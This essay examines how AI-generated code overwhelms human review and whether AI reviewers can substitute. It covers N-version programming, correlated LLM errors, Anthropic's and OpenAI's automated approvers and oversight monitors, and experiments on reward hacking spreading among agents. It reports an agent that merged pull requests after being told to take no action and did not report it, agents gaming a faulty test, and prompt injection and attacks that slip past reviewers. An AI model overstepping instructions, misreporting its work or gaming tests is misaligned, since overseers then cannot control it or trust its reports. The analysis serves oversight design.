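In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

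The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review went from about 19 percent to 84 percent. Applying these shares to the growth in volume shows where the extra changes went:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
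| With silent human approval only | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes, and engineers who submitted AI-written changes weren't unusually busy fixing them afterwards. That is decent evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But like DORA's change failure rate, it is weak evidence about rare disasters, and slow faults may not have appeared yet. The data also comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

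### Minutes per change

Suppose a team grows in the same proportions. It starts with 200 changes a month and ten reviewers, each with ten hours a month for reviewing, slightly less than the median developer spent at Google. Its typical change grows from 35 lines to 61, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. Reviewers read 200 lines an hour, the rate above which McIntosh and colleagues called a review hasty.

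| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 200 | 620 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Review hours a month | 100 | 150 |
| Minutes available per change | 30 | 14.5 |
| Minutes needed to read a typical change | 10.5 | 18.3 |
| Hours needed a month | 35 | 189 |

Reviewers went from having nearly three times as much time as they needed to being 39 hours short every month, so the team must let changes pile up, skim them or skip some. The true shortage would be worse, because a few very large changes raise the average size well above the typical size.

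The wait grows long before reviewers run out of hours. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and with changes arriving at random and taking varying times to read, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) × average review time

Here *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's available time that the work needs. At 35 percent, a change waits for about half its review time. At 90 percent it waits for nine times its review time, and at 100 percent or more the queue grows without limit. He and colleagues saw a similar slowdown. The slowest tenth of changes with a commented review used to take at least 63 hours from start to finish. That rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026, even though a much smaller share of the company's changes went through that queue.

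To bring *ρ* back to 35 percent, people in the example could review only about 170 of the 620 changes. If they chose the changes that could do the most damage, each one would get as much attention as before the growth. If they instead reviewed whichever changes came first, a database deletion would have about a one in four chance of being reviewed.

### Remedies and their evidence

None of these studies tested one remedy against another, so the evidence for each is indirect.

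Some usage data supports having people approve an agent's plan instead of its individual steps. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3 percent of its permission prompts. Many plan rejections must be about taste, such as preferring a different design, so the figures don't prove that people catch more dangerous actions in plans. They do suggest that people read the plans, and one plan can replace dozens of prompts.

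An approved plan is useful only if the agent has to keep to it. At Bashi AI, Manji told an agent to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Manji learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report. If a reviewer approves a plan to add a database column, the agent's account should have no permission to remove one, just as Terraform can't go beyond a saved plan when applying it.

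The best evidence for keeping each change small and simple is an experiment by Singh and others, which Rahman and colleagues describe. The 385 developers in it decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. They accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex, but labeling a revision as written by a person or an AI made no clear difference. A size limit doesn't reduce the total reading, though. If the example team split its 620 changes into 35-line pieces, it would have about 1,080 changes and still need 189 hours to read them. An agent can split its work in seconds, so the team should also limit how many agent changes each engineer can have waiting for review.

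Teams can require test results with every change, but agents often write the tests too, and reviewers told Rahman and colleagues that generated tests could be shallow or miss the risky behaviour. Evidence from outside the change is more useful. One of Manji's two engineers ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the automatic run. Both engineers said their reviews mattered when they checked the code against something else, such as real data or extreme values, and added little when they only read it. Two people's accounts are weak evidence, but they fit what happened at Citibank, where three people confirmed an entry without comparing it with the money received. To check a discount, Mei could work out the correct price of three kettles by hand and see whether the new code gives the same result.

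Sampling has not been tested directly, so the case for it rests on arithmetic. Suppose a team lets its 450 lowest-risk changes each month go live after automatic checks, and a person carefully reviews 60 of them, drawn at random. At 18 minutes each, that takes 18 hours, compared with 135 to review them all. If she finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 5 percent, so it takes several clean months to justify much confidence. If she finds three, the team has good reason to send more of that kind of change to a person before release. Changes that can't be undone should stay out of the sampled group.

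## When the second approver is another AI

A team whose agents write more changes than people can read may let another AI approve some of them. An AI reviewer can allow a change, block it or comment on it at any hour, often for a few cents. Its approval adds little protection if it misses the same faults as the agent that wrote the change. Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, when they tried to make programs reliable by writing several versions of each one.

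### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee's formula came from research on *N-version programming*, in which separately written versions of a program vote on the answer. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, a majority will fail on about 3 inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran each version on a million more and compared its answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

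Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

One of the shared faults shows how this can happen without copying. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Recruiting from two universities didn't help much, because students at both made the same mistakes.

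Algirdas Avizienis, who had promoted N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said that the student programmers had followed no proper development process, that 200 tests were too few, and that their own experiments had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the programmers had done their own testing before the 200 acceptance tests. They also found no sign in the published papers that the critics had tested for independence. The best evidence on their side came from a NASA study of 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The NASA team, which included one of the critics, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

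The extra versions were still useful. Majority votes among three of the 27 programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). But some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular group will be more reliable. Now that AI has made code cheap to write, people have started experimenting with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

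### Making the second check different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which explains why two similar checkers miss the same faults, assumes that both find the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the two use different methods. Let *t*ᴬ be the chance that a checker using method A misses a given fault, and *t*ᴮ the chance for method B. The share of faults that both miss is

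E[*t*ᴬ*t*ᴮ] = E[*t*ᴬ] × E[*t*ᴮ] + Cov(*t*ᴬ, *t*ᴮ)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if faults that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent checkers would.

For example, suppose half the faults in a shop's changes are slips in the code, and the other half are wrong requests that the code carries out correctly, such as a kettle discount that uses the product code for all kitchen products. A reviewer who reads the code misses 10 percent of the slips and 60 percent of the wrong requests, while one who compares the new prices with marketing's message misses 60 percent of the slips and 10 percent of the wrong requests. Each misses 35 percent of all faults. A pair of code readers would miss 18.5 percent, a pair whose misses were independent about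 12 percent, and a pair with one reviewer of each kind 6 percent.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a negative covariance in a real project. The only negative one they cite comes from an experiment they call contrived. They also warn that if the second method is much worse than the first, the pair can do worse than two checkers who both use the better method. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults that make programs fail together. That is a reason to doubt that one model with two differently worded prompts amounts to two reviewers, though people wrote the programs in that study.

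### Language models that share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Two models tended to agree more on their errors if they came from the same company or if both were accurate, even when the accurate models came from different companies.

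A reviewer that would have made the same mistake as the agent will think the agent's answer is right and approve it. Suppose an agent answers 100 four-option questions wrongly, and the reviewer knows the right answer to 60 of them. If the reviewer chose at random among the three wrong options on the other 40, it would match the agent and approve about 13 wrong answers. If it chose the same wrong option as the agent on 60 percent of those 40, it would approve 24.

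Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model to grade other models' answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever it had gotten the same question wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how alike two models are, called CAPA:

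κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is how often the two models would choose the same option, and *c*ₑ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. If two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right, *c*ₑ is about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent of the questions, κ is about 0.42. A κ of zero means they agree no more than chance predicts.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were often more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model gave a small Qwen model a score of 71 percent and a Llama model 67 percent, though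 on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

Using a different company's model therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison paired each model only with models from other developers.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote rejected many correct answers.

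All of these figures come from exams. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, but a program can go wrong in thousands of ways, so two models that both write faulty code may well make different mistakes.

### When models review code

Models can find faults in their own work when asked to look. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models flagged 70 of 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical tool had proved insecure. This is a best case because the researchers asked specifically about security and every sample was faulty.

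*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 programs and documents written by a Claude model, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company did no better than the Claude model that wrote the work. Song couldn't verify some of the records for the Claude reviews, so the comparison needs repeating.

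Which model writes the code and which reviews it can matter more than whether the two models differ. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A reviewer then read each draft without running it and returned a final version.

| Author | Correct with no review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
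| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 programs and broke 13. An approver that could only accept or refuse wouldn't have broken those 13, though it might have refused some of them. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts was very useful, but Claude working alone did slightly better at half the cost, so a team with both models could have let Claude write the code.

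Errors are hard for a reviewer to catch in code that has already passed its tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites, that had passed a standard set of tests. According to stricter tests and a further check by the researchers, 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, and could run the code. The best setting, Opus at high effort, still accepted 45 percent of the wrong changes. Opus at low effort accepted 67 percent. Across all nine settings, the reviewers rejected 41 percent of the wrong changes and 9 percent of the correct ones.

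By the same stricter tests, about 167 of every 1,000 agent-written Django changes that pass the standard tests are wrong. A reviewer that accepts 45 percent of those and rejects 9 percent of the correct ones would let through 75 wrong changes and about 758 correct ones, cutting the share of wrong changes from 17 to 9 percent. That reduction is useful, but it doesn't justify skipping human review of a payment program. The true catch rate may be higher, because the original requests for 32 of the 55 wrong changes may not have required what the stricter tests checked. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that runs such reviews.

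OpenAI uses the model that writes code in Codex, its coding agent, to review code as well, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. In daily use, the reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46 percent led to a change, compared with 53 percent of its comments on pull requests written by people. The company considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. In a separate test, however, a reviewer with little computing time missed more of the known bugs in Codex's code than in people's. This is consistent with the writer and reviewer sharing a blind spot, though Codex's remaining bugs may be harder to find.

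### Two reviewers already in use

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents whose commands another model can approve in place of the user. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, is the automated check that it compared with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the user's project folder.
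2. For everything else, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If it says block, the same model reconsiders the action with more careful reasoning, and may allow it.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

The reviewer model gets the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had already agreed. It also removes the results of commands, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer caught fewer actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

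In tests before auto mode became the default, the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary commands. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

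This check might not have saved the DataTalks.Club database. Grigorev had agreed to the destroy command, and the reviewer wouldn't have seen the contents of the state file, which held the evidence that the command would delete the course platform.

OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit its project but can't, for example, reach the internet. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox. In an example based on use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent switched to a safer method in four cases and asked the user a question in three.

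As with human approvers, a high approval rate proves little by itself. OpenAI measured this one on actions that users had already approved, so it mainly shows how rarely the reviewer blocks actions that users would allow. The tests on invented dangerous actions are more useful. The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of the actions in which the agent overreached, and 99.3 percent of those in which hidden instructions had misled the agent into leaking secrets or running an attacker's code. But people who attacked the system found ways to mislead it, and OpenAI warns that it can't give a guarantee.

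The two reviewers share different things with the agents they check. The details for OpenAI come partly from OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its user guide.

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Same as the agent's | Same as the agent's |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4, running as a Codex agent |
| User's messages | Sees them | Sees them |
| Agent's explanations | Doesn't see them | Sees the ones the agent shows to the user |
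| Results of commands | Doesn't see them | Sees the relevant ones, and can look things up |
| What it never checks | Edits in the project folder and pre-approved commands | Anything allowed in the sandbox |

OpenAI's reviewer could check the contents of a state file, so it is better placed to catch a destructive mistake. It is also easier to mislead, because it reads text that the agent or an attacker wrote. Anthropic's reviewer is less well placed to catch such a mistake but harder to mislead. Each reviewer comes from the same company as the agent it reviews, so if that company's training leads the agent to treat a dangerous command as harmless, the reviewer may do the same.

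### When other agents can see the verdict

An approval can also change what other agents do next. Suppose a shop's price test wrongly expects a £40 kettle to cost £36. An agent could pass the test by writing code that returns £36 for that one kettle. If the release system accepts this, other agents working on the shop's code will see that it worked.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how cheating spreads among AI agents. Each programming task included a wrong test, so no correct program could pass. The agents' instructions told them not to cheat and allowed them to stop and report the problem instead. Among agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated. The rate was 94 percent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4 percent among those that had seen only honest work.

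Rejecting the cheat didn't stop it from spreading, because agents could learn the method from a rejected change as well as from an accepted one. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too.

Warnings helped if they came early enough. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test before the system had given a verdict on the cheat, 20 percent of the agents that saw the warning went on to cheat, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted the cheat. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent.

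Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them used small programming problems with one faulty test. Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, and never copied the cheat. In a larger network of agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second.

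A company that uses several agents should run tests the agents can't see before it marks any change as accepted, as Vaid recommends. It could also keep rejected changes out of the records its agents read, though Vaid hasn't tested whether that works. A human approver who lets one cheat through may set an example for every agent that later works on the code.

### Steady, cheap and easy to test

AI reviewers don't get bored, and Anthropic's check worked as well in long sessions as in short ones. An AI reviewer also has no friendship with the author, no bonus that depends on the deadline, and no fear of annoying a department head.

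AI review is also cheap. In the study by Shen and colleagues, a review cost about 9 cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku, the smallest of the three models. Fifteen minutes of an engineer's time costs $25.

The low price makes an AI reviewer much easier to test than a person. Confirming a very low miss rate takes about 300 seeded faults, and a small team would need years to show that many to its human approvers without their realizing they were being tested. The team could run all of them through an AI reviewer in an afternoon, for about $26 at the price of an Opus review, and add 300 sound changes to count false alarms. The faults shouldn't come from public code, because the model may have learned the answers in training.

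A company can also choose how cautious the reviewer is. Anthropic's quick first decision missed 6.6 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 17 percent for the full process, but it wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary commands. At that rate, an agent that runs 10,000 commands would be wrongly blocked 850 times, while a team that releases 20 dangerous changes a month would have fewer than two wrongly blocked each month, if the rate carried over. A reviewer tuned to avoid interrupting programmers is therefore probably too lenient to guard a database.

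### One blind spot in every company

If 100 companies each have one of their own engineers approve changes, and each engineer has a 10 percent chance of missing a particular fault, the fault will get past about ten of them. If all 100 use the same AI reviewer instead, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model can't recognise the fault, the average is still ten, but the fault will get past either none of them or nearly all of them. This is already a practical concern, since OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025.

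Attackers make the odds worse because they can search for a fault that the reviewer misses. OpenAI publishes the code and default rules of Auto-review, so anyone can run a copy and try different commands until one gets through. An attacker can't rehearse against Mei this way, and if he submits bad changes to her until one succeeds, she'll probably notice. Publishing the code and rules also lets honest people find and report weaknesses.

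An AI reviewer also can't take responsibility. If Mei approves a change that loses customers' money, her employer can ask her why, retrain her or dismiss her, which gives her a reason to be careful. A company can replace a model, but the model loses nothing when that happens. This is why PCI SSC wants management approvals to stay with people.

People may also relax once an AI reviewer has passed a change. OpenAI warns that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Cymek found the same loafing in people who could see a reliable partner's verdicts. An approver should therefore record her own view before she sees the AI reviewer's.

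### What an AI approval counts for

Platform settings, such as GitHub's option to count Copilot's approvals, determine whether an AI's approval can replace a person's. Even with that option off, a team may be relying on AI approvals if its agents use engineers' accounts, as they did at Bashi AI, because GitHub can't distinguish an agent's approval from the engineer's.

At SLSA's highest level, an AI approval counts for nothing, however good the reviewer is, because the standard trusts only people to review changes.

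A team can use an AI reviewer without letting it replace a human approver by making its review a required status check. The check blocks a change that fails, but passing it doesn't count as an approval. The AI reviewer can then only add caution, unless it influences the people who approve after it. As with any status check, the team should accept the result only from the reviewer's own app.

### Choosing a pairing

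Two checks can differ in who does them, what information they use, how they work and what goals the checker has. Training and instructions push a model towards a goal even without a financial incentive. OpenAI separates its reviewer from its main agent partly because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat approval as an obstacle.

The studies of models suggest that changing the model alone helps somewhat, if the new one reviews well. Changing the information the reviewer gets should help more when the mistake is in the request, because two models that read the same wrong ticket will both accept the code. No study seems to have compared all the pairings below, so the entries are judgements.

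| Who checks the agent's change | Different person or model? | Different information? | Different method? | Different incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | No | No | Hardly | No |
| The same model, in a new session | No | Slightly, since it hasn't seen the agent's reasoning | Reads instead of writing | Partly, if its only task is to find faults |
| Another company's model, reading the same code and ticket | Yes, but with overlapping mistakes | No | Reads instead of writing | Partly |
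| An AI reviewer that runs the code on real past orders | Depends on the model | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The engineer who instructed the agent | Yes | No, since any misunderstanding of the request is the engineer's own | Yes | No, the engineer wants the change released |
| A colleague who reads only an AI reviewer's findings | Yes | No | Hardly | Yes |
| A colleague who compares the effect with the original request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially if she is on call when it fails |
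| That colleague, plus an AI reviewer that reads the code | Yes, twice | Yes | Yes, two methods | Yes |
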